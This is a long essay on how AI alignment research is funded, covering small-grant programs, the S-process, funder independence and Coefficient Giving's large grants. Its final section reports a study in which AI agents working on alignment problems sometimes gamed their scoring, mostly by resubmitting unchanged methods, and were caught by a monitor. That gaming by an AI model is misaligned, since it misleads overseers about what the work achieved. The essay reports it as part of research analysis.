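Fast Grants, a private program, took the opposite approach and made many small awards to scientists who were already working. Tyler Cowen, Patrick Collison and Patrick Hsu set it up in April 2020 because leading virologists told them they could not get money quickly. According to their 2021 account in the online magazine Future, the program launched about ten days after they had the idea.

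The Fast Grants application took less than 30 minutes to fill in. The organizers sent the first decisions within 48 hours and later ones within two weeks, compared with 200 to 600 days for a typical NIH application. They raised over $50 million, received more than 6,000 applications and funded more than 260 of them, or about 4%. Grants ranged from $10,000 to $500,000, according to *Fast Grants*, a page by the Audacious Project, one of the program's backers.

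Twenty reviewers, mostly early in their careers, spent perhaps 20 to 40 hours each on screening, an average of four to eight minutes of total reviewing time per application. At least three reviewers read each winning proposal, but they did not have to agree, and the organizers looked for projects that one or two reviewers thought were very much worth funding. The organizers said they valued speed over perfection or fairness. They doubted that more time would have changed many decisions, although nobody tested this.

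The organizers later surveyed the scientists they had funded:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| The work would not have happened without the grant | 64% |
| The grant sped the work up by a few months | 32% |
| Would change their research "a lot" if they could spend existing funding freely | 78% |
| Would become more ambitious with flexible funding | 81% |
| Would work outside their usual field | 62% |
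| Would pursue more hypotheses that others think unlikely | 44% |
| Spend over a quarter of their time on grant applications | 57% |

These answers come from grant winners, who had reasons to rate the program generously, and people tend to overstate what they would do with more freedom. The organizers discount the first figure because most of the scientists might eventually have found money elsewhere. Their best guess is that Fast Grants sped up some quite important work by perhaps six months, and they say the program did not change when the vaccines arrived.

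Some of the grants still produced real gains. One supported a Yale saliva test that worked as well as nasal swabs, which were scarce at the time. Others helped increase US sequencing of new variants about sixfold around the start of 2021. The organizers had expected to find neglected scientists outside the most prestigious universities, but a large fraction of the grants went to people at the top twenty institutions, so small awards did not by themselves bring in new people.

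Lack of money was also not always what delayed research. Fast Grants paid for several US trials of existing drugs, but very few took place, usually because university ethics boards and administrators were slow to approve them. More than a year into the pandemic, US trials had been completed for only ten COVID-19 drugs. Britain's RECOVERY trial, by contrast, had the cooperation of a national health service. A funder trying to speed up alignment work would have a similar problem with researchers who need access to a company's unreleased models, because a faster grant doesn't help them if the company takes six months to approve access.

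Most grantees already had a laboratory and were already studying COVID-19, which is partly why they could start work within days on modest sums. As with the Canadian and Japanese grants, someone else usually paid the lead researcher's salary.

### When to coordinate

Gross and Sampat suggest that how widely to distribute crisis research depends on how capable people outside the leading institutions are, how easily the work can be divided, and how easily the funder can tell good results from bad. If any of these is unfavorable, they think concentration becomes more attractive. Radar work was hard to divide, which favored concentration. The search for malaria drugs suited wide distribution on all three counts, since any competent chemist could make a compound and a shared screening program could test it.

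Much alignment research can be divided among teams. One team can study deception in a small model while another builds a monitoring tool, and neither needs to wait for the other. Judging the work is harder. In *TASTE*, safety researchers barely agreed on which of two proposals was better, although finished results may be easier to judge. If there is an objective test, as with verified software, a funder can spread the work widely and keep whatever passes, but spreading work that has to be judged by taste produces results that nobody can rank.

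Central coordination also takes staff, and Gross and Sampat note that it can be unproductive or even harmful when time is short and managers are already stretched thin. OSRD had 1,500 people at its peak, in a year when it spent about $160 million, or roughly $2.5 billion in 2020 dollars. Coefficient Giving, with about 75 people working on AI safety, could not direct research the way OSRD did without hiring many more.

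Scientists can also mobilize without central direction. By April 2021 they had written over 130,000 academic articles on COVID-19, mostly on their own initiative, covering far more subjects than Warp Speed did, from mask wearing to ventilation. But no one was collecting the open questions about schools or masks, assigning them to researchers and summarizing the answers for decision-makers. This coordination costs little compared with vaccine factories. An alignment funder could do it by publishing and updating a list of unanswered questions, without controlling who receives grants.

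### How far the analogy holds

All of these programs had a clear test of success, which was whether a bomb exploded, a vaccinated group had fewer infections, or a patient survived. Such tests allowed the bomb's managers to drop the centrifuge and RECOVERY to produce a clear result in three months. Alignment has no such test for whether a system more capable than people will behave as they intend, so a crash program could hit all of its targets without answering that question.

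The underlying science was also further along. Physicists had discovered fission before the war, Oxford scientists had purified penicillin, and British scientists gave the Americans the cavity magnetron, which made microwave radar practical. The mRNA vaccines drew on decades of basic research, and NIH-funded work before 2020 had produced the stabilized spike protein that both Moderna and BioNTech used. OSRD did fund some basic research on fission, so a crisis program can support such research when the possible benefit is large enough. But that work began from a demonstrated physical effect. Some areas of alignment, such as AI control, have working methods that engineers could improve. Others don't yet have a comparable starting point.

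OSRD's best-funded year would cost roughly $3 billion today, and Manifund's total for AI safety giving in 2026 is more than half of that. AI safety funders can afford several rival research programs, as OSRD could, but not the next stage, the equivalent of full-size plants. In alignment, that stage might mean training many large models to compare safety methods, which AI companies and governments can afford.

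OSRD also had powers that no alignment funder has. Bush reported directly to the president, and the military was a single customer that could order its troops to use what scientists developed. After researchers established in 1943 that the malaria drug atabrine was safe, General MacArthur effectively ordered his men to take it. By October 1941, before the United States entered the war, OSRD had involved 78% of the country's top physicists. Alignment funders must persuade several competing companies to adopt a method, and those companies hire many of the best researchers.

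The historical record may favor programs that succeeded. Suppose governments launch 20 crash programs and five succeed. If historians write about all five successes but only three of the failures, readers will think that such programs work five times out of eight, when the true rate is one in four. The history of OSRD also comes partly from the people who ran it, and Gross and Sampat warn that some of them had their own policy aims.

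When President Nixon called for a war on cancer in 1971, he asked for the same kind of concentrated effort that had split the atom and put people on the moon. Some supporters hoped for a cure by 1976. Instead, the age-adjusted US death rate from cancer kept rising until 1991. Cancer turned out to be many diseases, and scientists did not yet understand how most of them began. Much of the research proved valuable later, and treatments for some cancers, such as childhood leukemia, improved a great deal. But it failed as a program with a deadline, and more money or better management would probably not have changed that.

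OSRD had failures of this kind too. The synthetic penicillin program produced nothing useful before the war ended, although its findings helped chemists make new penicillins in the 1950s. The malaria program's main discovery, chloroquine, came too late for the war but became one of the most important malaria drugs in the world. Bush did not know when the war would end, just as alignment funders do not know when advanced AI will arrive.

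## Small grants and independent funders in alignment

Many people who apply for small alignment grants have no laboratory or salary, unlike most winners of Fast Grants. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) began making such grants in 2017, when few other funders did. The fund was a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that supports a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good.

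### The Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund made about 820 grants worth $35.5 million, or roughly $43,000 each, to individuals, new organizations and new projects. It relied mostly on part-time managers who spent most of their working hours on research, policy or running organizations, on the theory that people who do a kind of work judge it best. The fund gave away $5–6 million a year through 2024, but only $1.2 million in 2025, and it closed in August 2026.

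*Closing the LTFF*, the managers' announcement, gives several reasons for the closure. Other funders now make many small grants in technical safety, policy and career changes, and the managers thought they had better uses for their time. The manager who wrote it also doubted that a shortage of evaluators' time was the main obstacle to spending billions well, and thought a bigger problem was failing to notice important considerations that others underrate.

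Some of the grants that this manager found most exciting also created legal risk for CEA and took up a disproportionate amount of time, because they went to individuals, companies or work close to politics. Over time, the manager began to consider only grants that CEA could comfortably handle. The people choosing the grants had considerable formal independence, but they all worked within CEA's tolerance for risk.

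CEA replaced the LTFF with the Transformative AI Fund, which has a full-time head. According to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the new fund aims to make fast, early grants and to tolerate failure, because its founders expect a lot of new money and too few organizations to spend it. The LTFF's managers chose not to pass on the old name because they thought the fund's record mostly reflected the judgment of particular people. About $2.8 million of the remaining $3.7 million was set aside for existing applicants, mostly through Lightcone Commons, where several of the managers planned to keep working.

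Outsiders have reviewed the LTFF as a grantmaker, but no known study traces what its grants produced. Giving What We Can evaluated the LTFF in 2023 and then relied on it for recommendations to donors, according to the charity's *Effective Altruism Funds*. *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* explains that the charity has not extended that approval to the new fund, which has a different team and scope. Data for a study of what the grants produced would be hard to get. The LTFF's last narrative report covers grants up to March 2024, and Manifund found about 123 grants, worth $4.9 million, missing from the public database.

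### Regrantors, rapid grants and open calls

Manifund's regrantors can approve grants alone, so a project can have its money within days. Manifund publishes every grant. Regrantors rely on what they already know about people in the field, which makes their decisions quick but probably favors applicants they have met. One regrantor, Marcus Abramovitch, runs an open call, the Falcon Fund, with $500,000 to give and decisions in about a week.

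Manifund also houses grantmaking.ai, which gave away $1 million from a single donor in the summer of 2026. Of the 581 applications it received, reviewers screened out 143 and endorsed 91. It funded 33 projects, with an average grant of about $30,000.

BlueDot Impact runs three grant programs. Its rapid grants average about $3,000, take about 15 minutes to apply for and arrive after about five days. Its career transition grants, for people moving into AI safety or biosecurity full-time, average nearly $60,000. The newest program makes seed grants of $20,000 to $200,000 to start projects and organizations. BlueDot publishes no totals for the seed grants, but the other two programs had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million by 1 November 2026. The 95 career transition grants were 7% of those grants but 62% of the money. Coefficient Giving closed its program for career changes in September and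 sent those applicants to BlueDot, so they can now apply to only one of these two funders.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, runs the Alignment Project, which makes larger grants, mostly in academic fields. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports over 800 applications in the first round, from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff shortlisted 101 applicants and helped them improve their plans and budgets, then expert reviewers and a moderation board chose 60. For example, economists from Yale and MIT are applying incentive theory to the control of AI systems, and a Stanford group is testing a training algorithm whose results should follow a known probability distribution. Since many of these researchers have university posts, the Canadian and Norwegian grant studies are a better guide to this program than to BlueDot's.

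| Program | Applications | Grants | Money | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot rapid grants | no figure | 1,181 | $3.5M | $3,000 |
| BlueDot career transition grants | no figure | 95 | $5.65M | $59,000 |
| grantmaking.ai | 581 | 33 | $1M | $30,000 |
| Manifund, January–October 2026 | no figure | about 167 projects | $7.05M | $42,000 |
| Alignment Project, first round | over 800 | 60 | up to £27M | up to £450,000 |

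The £27 million is the total the Alignment Project's backers had contributed, and AISI planned a second round, so the true average is probably lower. All of these programs fund many projects, but only Manifund's regranting also divides the funding decisions among several people. The Alignment Project, for example, has 15 backers besides AISI but a single selection process.

### How the S-process divides the money

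The S-process tries to give several people real influence over grants without making funders hand over control. It works roughly like this:

1. Each evaluator draws a curve for each applicant, showing how much good the next dollar would do after the applicant has already received a given amount.
2. The funders read the evaluations, listen to the evaluators argue, and decide how much money to put behind each one.
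3. Software gives each evaluator's next dollar to the applicant with the highest remaining value on that evaluator's curves, until the money runs out.
4. If two evaluators want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to the money behind them.

Suppose one funder has $600,000 and lets an evaluator, Ana, decide how to spend it, while another has $300,000 and lets a second evaluator, Ben, decide. Ana wants to give project X up to $300,000 and the rest to project Y. Ben thinks X is worth at most $150,000 and prefers project Z after that.

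Both evaluators want X to have its first $150,000. Ana has twice as much money as Ben, so she pays $100,000 of it and he pays $50,000. Ana also pays the next $150,000, which only she wants X to have. That leaves her $350,000 for Y and him $250,000 for Z.

Now suppose Ben writes a convincing criticism of Y, and the larger funder moves $300,000 from Ana to Ben. Ben then has twice as much money as Ana, so he pays $100,000 of the shared part of X and she pays $50,000.

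| | Money behind Ana | Money behind Ben | X gets | Y gets | Z gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | $600,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 | $350,000 | $250,000 |
| After the larger funder moves $300,000 | $300,000 | $600,000 | $300,000 | $100,000 | $500,000 |

X gets the same amount either way because both evaluators like it. The funders' views of the evaluators decide everything else.

Lightcone Commons says that every donor would rather give last and let others pay for the projects everyone likes, and the split solves this problem too. But Ben could still cheat. In the first case, if he left X off his list, Ana would pay for all of it and he would have $50,000 more for Z. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who has evaluated grants this way in four rounds, accepts in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that people can game the system to some extent but thinks that others would notice.

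### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) was the first to use the S-process. In its 2026 main round, twelve evaluators, whom SFF calls recommenders, worked in three tracks. The round led to 115 grants worth $63.13 million, an average of about $549,000 each. Jaan Tallinn is paying $34.10 million of that and Dustin Moskovitz $29.03 million.

SFF had expected to recommend $14–28 million, including $2–4 million through the Freedom Track. That track ended up with $31.22 million, about half the final total, while the Main Track got $13.49 million. The funders evidently changed their minds after seeing the recommendations, as the S-process is meant to allow, which meant that neither applicants nor recommenders could predict what anyone would get.

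*SFF is very suboptimal* is a main-track recommender's account of the round. SFF told recommenders to expect 30 hours of work, or nine minutes for each of about 200 proposals. In one early task they had an hour to glance at 150 to 200 applications and score their interest in each, or 18 to 24 seconds per application. This recommender read no application in full. The software lost some notes, and some recommenders drew curves that did not match their opinions. One person's curves implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million, until a colleague objected. The process took five months from the deadline to the decisions.

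Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), which runs the process, replied that recommenders had to form opinions on only 50 proposals and could divide up the rest. It found four damaged notes in its records. It also said that "speculators", who can approve quick grants alone, gave out more than $8 million in April and May, so some applicants did not have to wait. Zvi thought the criticisms were valid but had a positive view of SFF overall. Even the critic guessed that SFF's grants achieve over half of what a better system could achieve with the same budget.

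Some of the round's problems were unrelated to software. SFC had tried to limit funding for advocacy, and in September its chief executive said the process had caused confusion and delays and that SFC had declined to handle some grants its evaluators recommended. As at the LTFF, the organization handling the paperwork limited what independent evaluators could fund.

### Lightcone Commons

Oliver Habryka, a former LTFF manager, built Lightcone Commons to run the S-process with less work for everyone. Applicants answer four questions, and evaluators can ignore areas they know little about. Funders can join or leave at any time. Invited "direct grantors" can approve grants alone between rounds. If the next round backs the same project, the first money that round allocates repays the grantor's budget.

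Lightcone Commons has now decided its first round. At launch Habryka expected $15–25 million, but by 1 November the platform's estimate was about $45 million. One of the first grants to become public was $275,000 for Manifold Markets, a prediction market site. The platform plans to hold rounds monthly instead of quarterly, which would bring decisions much closer to the speed of small grants.

Evaluators earn 2% of the money funders send through them. On $45 million, that is at most $900,000, or an average of $60,000 for each of the fifteen evaluators. This is a reasonable way to attract good people, but it also rewards evaluators for recommending what funders already like.

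### The case against central grantmaking

Many AI company employees will soon have a lot of money to give away. Zvi predicts that, by default, they will fund safe, easily explained projects or give to large, cautious grantmakers that make correlated mistakes, and that small, strange projects will get nothing as a result.

Habryka also argues that the S-process encourages honesty. Staff at a foundation share a reputation, so they have a reason to present a united front to the donor and not criticize each other's grants. In the S-process, evaluators with different views compete for the same money, so they have a reason to point out each other's mistakes. The recommender who criticized SFF is less sure of this, and argues in *Considerations against s-process philanthropy* that evaluators who compete for a donor's money will tell the donor what the donor wants to hear, perhaps even more than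 a foundation's staff would.

Dependence on one funder's taste is the most serious complaint, because Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of expected giving in 2026. But extra funders help only if they pay for things Coefficient would not. If Coefficient would bring an organization's budget up to $2 million whatever anyone else gave, a $500,000 grant from SFF would save Coefficient $500,000 and leave the organization no better off. The critical recommender thought SFF's recommenders gave this too little thought, even though Coefficient's main funder is often happy to fund such organizations alone and leave other donors to back the good projects it can't.

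Evidence that central grantmakers miss good projects is mostly anecdotal. Timaeus, Manifund's favorite example, shows that Manifund's regrantors were early, which matters a lot in a field with a deadline. It doesn't show that they funded a project Coefficient would never have funded.

### Review costs and weak applications

*Considerations against s-process philanthropy* lists several things that a foundation can do but that are hard for panelists who serve for three months and then return to other jobs. A foundation can make one person responsible for following an organization over the years, handle sensitive grants in private, and offer money on condition that the recipient changes its plans. It can also decide that a project should exist and look for people to do it. One commenter who had tried this kind of active grantmaking said that each grant took days to months of work, which is easily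 wasted if no budget has been agreed in advance.

SFC replied that about half of its recommenders return each year and that its 30 to 40 speculators provide continuity. Speculators and regrantors can also look for projects themselves, though usually with less money.

Small grants are also expensive to award. If each of the 581 applicants to grantmaking.ai spent five hours applying, which is only a guess, they spent about 88 hours for every project funded. At $50 an hour that is $4,400, or 15% of the average grant. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which chose eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round, would have had a similar ratio. A shorter application would take each person less time, but SFC warns that it would attract more careless proposals and take reviewers' attention away from the others. The jump in applicants after the British Academy introduced its lottery suggests that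 this is a real risk.

Reviewers endorsed only 16% of the applications to grantmaking.ai. If that is typical, additional small funders would mostly reject the same weak proposals. But the reviewers may have misjudged many applications, since safety researchers in *TASTE* could hardly agree on which of two proposals was better.

Weak proposals also cause problems for funders who decide late. An applicant rejected by three well-informed funders can still apply to a fourth, so the fourth funder sees a worse set of applicants than the first and may not know it unless the funders share notes.

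### The unilateralist's curse

If any one of many people can fund a project, the most optimistic person decides whether it gets funded. When the project is harmful, that is the person who has overestimated its value the most. This problem, called the unilateralist's curse, gets worse as the number of people who can fund the project grows.

Suppose a project's true value is −1, meaning that it would do harm. Each decider sees that value with a random error, which follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and funds the project if it looks better than zero. One decider makes this mistake about 16% of the time. With n deciders whose errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one of them funds it is

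1 − (1 − 0.16)^n

| Deciders who can each act alone | Chance that the harmful project gets money |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 22 (as many as Manifund's regrantors) | 98% |

A panel of five that needed a majority would make the mistake only about 3% of the time.

The same arithmetic helps good ideas that most people misjudge. If each decider has only a 10% chance of recognizing an odd but excellent project, one decider will probably reject it, but at least one of ten will fund it 65% of the time (1 − 0.9^10). Critics of central grantmaking and people who worry about the curse are therefore describing the same effect on different projects.

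Ten independent funders can do better than one if each sets a higher bar than they would alone. If each of the ten funds only projects that look better than about 1.1, the harmful project's chance of funding falls back to 16%. A good project with a true value of 1 would still be funded more than 99% of the time, compared with 84% for a single funder who backs anything that looks better than zero.

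That result depends on the ten people making different mistakes. If they all made the same ones, they would act as one very strict person, who would fund the good project only 45% of the time. If the only problem were random error, it would be best to average all ten estimates and make a single decision. Independent deciders do better than an average when people disagree for lasting reasons, such as different expectations about how AI will develop, because averaging tends to discard projects that only one person believes in.

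How much the curse matters depends on what a bad grant can do. A $3,000 rapid grant for a failed project mostly wastes $3,000. The worrying projects are those that could do harm, such as research that speeds up dangerous capabilities or a campaign that turns the public against the field. In November, Nathan Young, who works with Lightcone Commons, asked for examples of grants that had done harm in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?* (Young, 2026). Young worried that the field might be returning to the freewheeling regranting of 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX was funding it. A list of harmful grants would be valuable because both sides of this argument currently rely on hypothetical ones.

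SFF has begun to check risky cases separately. In 2026 it asked nine outside organizations for their opinions on 30 to 35 grants whose overall effect was in dispute, but gave them no veto. After the round, SFF withdrew its recommendation for one researcher because of public statements it found objectionable, although the researcher had already received a speculator's grant. Lightcone Commons gives funders no way to block each other's grants, which protects unusual projects but leaves the platform with little defense against a harmful project that a single funder likes.

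### How independent these funders are

Many of these funders have the same donors, evaluators and applicants.

| Funder | Where the money comes from | Who chooses | Links to other funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFF | Tallinn and Moskovitz | Twelve recommenders advise the two funders | Moskovitz is also Coefficient's main donor |
| Lightcone Commons | Tallinn, Moskovitz, the LTFF and others | Fifteen evaluators advise the funders | The head of the Transformative AI Fund is an evaluator, and the platform imports applications from the LTFF, Manifund and grantmaking.ai |
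| Manifund | Various donors | Regrantors and donors | The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund gave $2.77M through it by 1 November, equal to about two-fifths of its 2026 total |
| BlueDot | $71M raised, including $25.6M from Coefficient | Its own staff | Coefficient sends it applicants |
| Alignment Project | UK government and 15 backers, including OpenAI and Anthropic | One moderation board | Its backers include the Tactical Opportunities Fund and ARIA |

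Lightcone Commons started with pledges of about $24 million, of which about $15 million came from Tallinn and Moskovitz. Two of the nine recommenders named in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* also evaluate grants for Lightcone Commons. The social circle was already narrow in 2021. According to *Zvi's Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)*, more than half of the money in an SFF round that year went to organizations that openly identified with effective altruism.

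Sharing applicants does little harm. When fifteen evaluators can read the same application, an unusual project gets fifteen chances at funding by applying once, and funders can more easily see who else has turned it down. Sharing evaluators is worse, because a project that one of them misjudges may lose its chance at two funders. Sharing donors has mixed effects. Moskovitz's money reaches different projects through SFF than through Coefficient because different people advise on it, but if Moskovitz stopped giving, Coefficient, SFF and BlueDot would all lose money.

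The same is true of a fall in the value of AI companies. Chen asked people in the field how likely it was that the leading companies would lose around 80% of their value within two years. One cited a 10% estimate from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, but would have guessed higher. Another suggested that a crash might not matter much, since it would probably mean AI was advancing more slowly and safety work was less urgent. But organizations that had to close in a crash would still be gone when progress resumed.

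Some newer funders have fewer of these links. The Astralis Foundation takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, and it has more than a dozen donors, none of whom dominates. It does not accept unsolicited applications, so it is of little use to someone outside its network. The GTR AI Safety Fund in Berlin does take applications. Jan Beckers, a German technology investor, has promised it €50 million over three to seven years. The two funders together expect to give about $110 million in 2026, roughly a tenth of what Coefficient expects to give.

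By a strict count, alignment has perhaps a hundred people who can approve a small grant alone. Most are speculators and regrantors, and the group depends heavily on two donors. This arrangement protects better against one person's blind spot than against a donor losing interest. These people also control only modest sums. An SFF speculator's whole budget is less than the average grant in SFF's main round.

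### Activity and results

Almost all the figures these funders publish count applications, grants and dollars. The results they do report are usually further funding. BlueDot says the 50 past participants in its five-day incubator have raised over $10 million in outside funding. Halcyon Futures, which helps start new organizations, reports $500 million in follow-on funding. As with Timaeus, this mostly shows that funders agree with each other, and many of them share donors and evaluators.

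If all 33 winners at grantmaking.ai came from the 91 applications that reviewers endorsed, the other 58 applicants are a better comparison group. So are the 41 shortlisted teams that the Alignment Project turned down. An evaluator could check in two years whether the winners were doing more useful alignment research than the others. But reviewers probably picked the better proposals from each group, and the groups are small. Either comparison would reliably detect only effects of about 0.7 standard deviations or larger, by the formula from the section on lotteries, adjusted for unequal groups. Most grants are likely to have much smaller effects.

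BlueDot could run a randomized trial of its small grants. It made 104 rapid grants in the 17 days before 1 November, about six a day. A trial that could detect a small effect needs about 525 people who get a grant and 525 similar people who don't. If a quarter of BlueDot's grants went to borderline applicants chosen by lottery, it would have enough recipients in about a year at that rate. It could then ask both groups, for example, whether they were still working on AI safety twelve months later. This would be the first measurement of whether small grants change what people in this field do, though it would not show whether anyone had made AI safer. Few science funders make enough awards to attempt such a trial.

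## Large grants to single organizations in alignment

Grants of $160 million are too rare to compare in that kind of trial, so funders have to judge them by the arguments for making them and by how similar bets turned out. Coefficient Giving makes the largest grants in alignment, and in September 2026 the head of its AI safety and biosecurity work explained why they were getting larger.

### Coefficient Giving's expansion

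Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. (Manifund's higher figure for 2025, $409 million, covers everything in two of the foundation's funds.)

Coefficient is hurrying partly because its leaders think transformative AI may be close. It is also preparing for new donors, though it doesn't know how much they will give or when. Organizations need time to hire and plan before they can spend large sums well, so Coefficient thinks money they receive today is worth more than money in two years. Stan wrote in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) that the next wave of funding depended on two AI companies' stock market listings. If the wave is small or late,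 the organizations that grew in preparation for it will need Coefficient to keep paying for their larger staffs.

Coefficient now encourages its strongest grantees to ask for more, including money for computing and higher salaries. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, got $68 million for three years, more than twice what it had received over the previous four years. Coefficient has also shortened its investigations and cut the number of people who must approve a grant. Twelve days after first talking to Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal winner, it approved an initial $10 million for the institute he founded, which will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. A separate team, which Claire Zabel set up in 2025, works out what the foundation should do if transformative AI arrives within a few years. The other AI teams each cover a subject and plan for a range of arrival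 dates.

Coefficient is short of staff time, which it calls the main limit on its impact, and this strongly favors large grants. If a grantmaker needs 200 hours to investigate a $20 million grant and 20 hours to investigate a $100,000 one, the large grant moves $100,000 per hour of work and the small one $5,000. The small grant would have to do 20 times as much good per dollar to be an equally good use of the grantmaker's time. Coefficient's preference for large grants is therefore not evidence that alignment research has good returns to grant size. The calculation changes if someone else can investigate the small grants, as BlueDot now does for career-change grants.

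Faster approval leaves outsiders with little to check. On 1 November, Manifund found that Coefficient's public database listed about $287 million of 2026 grants in the two funds. The database did not include the grants to Resolution, Redwood Research or Tsimerman's institute.

### Project Tailwind

Coefficient also wants to fund organizations that don't exist yet. In September it launched Project Tailwind, a call for founders of AI safety initiatives. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* calls top talent the bottleneck to progress, and the foundation is using talent scouts, pitch days and a bounty for successful referrals to find more of it. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes three stages of funding:

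| Stage | Amount | Purpose | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | $200,000–2M | Develop an idea, build a team and test the approach | 9–18 months |
| Seed | $2–20M | Launch an organization and expand it | 18–36 months |
| Scale | $20M–200M or more | Start an organization with an exceptional team, or expand one with a strong record | No fixed length |

A founder whose work is going well can apply for the next stage after as little as three months. Like a mission agency's milestones, these stages let Coefficient learn about a project before committing much money. But the top stage allows Coefficient to give a new organization the largest kind of grant straight away, and it loses that advantage when it does so.

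Founders can propose ideas that aren't on Coefficient's list. The foundation advises them to talk first to people already working on the problem, since some ideas would do better as a new team inside an existing organization. This should reduce duplication, but it also means fewer separate organizations.

Coefficient Giving's history is a reason to keep making small grants. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*, many of its most important grantees did not look important at first. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a side project by students linked to Stanford who thought the field should have a summer program. The project became MATS, now a well-known training program for alignment researchers. Coefficient chose this example because the project succeeded, just as Manifund chose Timaeus.

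### Resolution's grant and its case for size

Resolution launched in June 2026 under the name Sequent. Its founders came from AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus. Geoffrey Irving, formerly AISI's chief scientist, leads it. Daniel Murfet, another founder, had given up a tenured post in mathematics to direct research at Timaeus.

The grant that Resolution announced in July has a base of $108 million. Another $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the organization needs. Coefficient confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation and is the only initial funder. Resolution hopes to raise larger sums from several sources once it has shown some success. The base also includes a small regranting budget for good alignment research elsewhere and for infrastructure that the whole field uses.

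The $160 million is almost as much as Coefficient committed to all its AI safety work in 2024. Resolution wants 40 to 80 staff by mid-2028. If it spent about $330,000 per person per year, as the Lean FRO does, 60 people would cost about $20 million a year and the base would last more than five years. The base will probably run out much sooner, because Resolution pays well above nonprofit salaries and plans to spend heavily on computing.

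AI companies mostly look for bad behavior in a model and train it away, which gives little assurance about situations nobody has tested. Resolution wants principled reasons to expect good behavior before anyone builds a superintelligent system. It studies debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge answers too hard to check directly. It also studies singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how neural networks learn. Singular learning theory might show when during training an intervention has the most effect, and debate might show what the intervention should be. The founders don't think any single approach is very likely to succeed, but they hope partial success in one area will fill a gap in another.

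They argue that this requires one large organization. If superintelligence arrives in three years, separate groups that share ideas every six months get six exchanges, while colleagues who talk every week get about 150. A larger organization can also spread the cost of good security over many projects, and AI companies may insist on it before sharing their newest models.

Automation is the other reason for a large grant. AI agents can now run experiments and do serious mathematics, and Resolution expects most of its impact to come from using them heavily, which requires a lot of computing. It thinks theory makes relying on agents safer, because proofs and experiments are separate ways to catch a false result. It also thinks superintelligence could be so near that people working at the usual academic pace would finish too late.

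To avoid uniform thinking, Resolution gives its research directors substantial freedom over direction, hiring and culture, though they all report to Irving. They still share one assumption, that automation will work well enough. Suppose five lines of research each have a 10% chance of success. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%

Now suppose none can succeed unless automation works. Each line still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls:

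| Chance that automation works | Each line's chance if it does | Chance that at least one line succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 34% |
| 20% | 50% | 19% |

Combining partial results could easily make up for the smaller loss, but probably not for the larger one.

### How far automated research works today

The best evidence on automation comes from Anthropic. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to fix ten known problems in small open models, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tested each for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and posted the results to a shared forum.

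A separate program scored each method on three to five benchmarks. It measured how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the method had closed:

gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that went from 0.6 to 0.8 had closed half the gap to 1.0. The program combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve one of them scored zero overall. It also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

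The top method for each of the ten problems also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains held on larger models. Chen and colleagues then paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the problems. On average, the agents beat the best human idea after 6.4 hours. At $4 an hour each, five agents cost about $130 in that time, not counting GPUs, while eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200. But the safety researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

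These results don't show that automated research needs a large organization. Running five agents for the full 48 hours costs about $960 plus GPU time, compared with $3,000 for BlueDot's average rapid grant. In 30 runs of each kind, agents that started from a human researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. This is evidence that problems with clear benchmarks don't need many expert researchers, though people still had to build the benchmarks.

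The forum seemed to help. Agents working on sycophancy closed 23.3% of the gap with it and 17.1% without it, though Chen and colleagues ran each version only once. That is somewhat encouraging for Resolution, but researchers in separate organizations can also share a forum. The agents also used similar methods. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods relied on training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. On power-seeking, 95% used the same general type of training. Adding more copies of one model may therefore mostly add more attempts at the same idea.

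Resolution's own research is harder to automate because no benchmark can measure whether a theory of alignment is right. Even with clear rules, 39 of the 1,601 methods that the Anthropic agents produced involved cheating, mostly resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score by luck. A monitor caught these cases, but on problems that people can't easily judge, an automated researcher's mistakes could pass unnoticed. Irving and Jacob Pfau, another of Resolution's founders, make this argument in a 2026 paper they co-wrote, and Resolution admits that automation may not work in time.

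The need to check what agents produce is the best argument for hiring many strong researchers. It also limits how much computing is worth buying. If 60 people can carefully check 200 results a month, agents that produce 2,000 add little unless proofs or experiments can automatically reject most of the bad ones.

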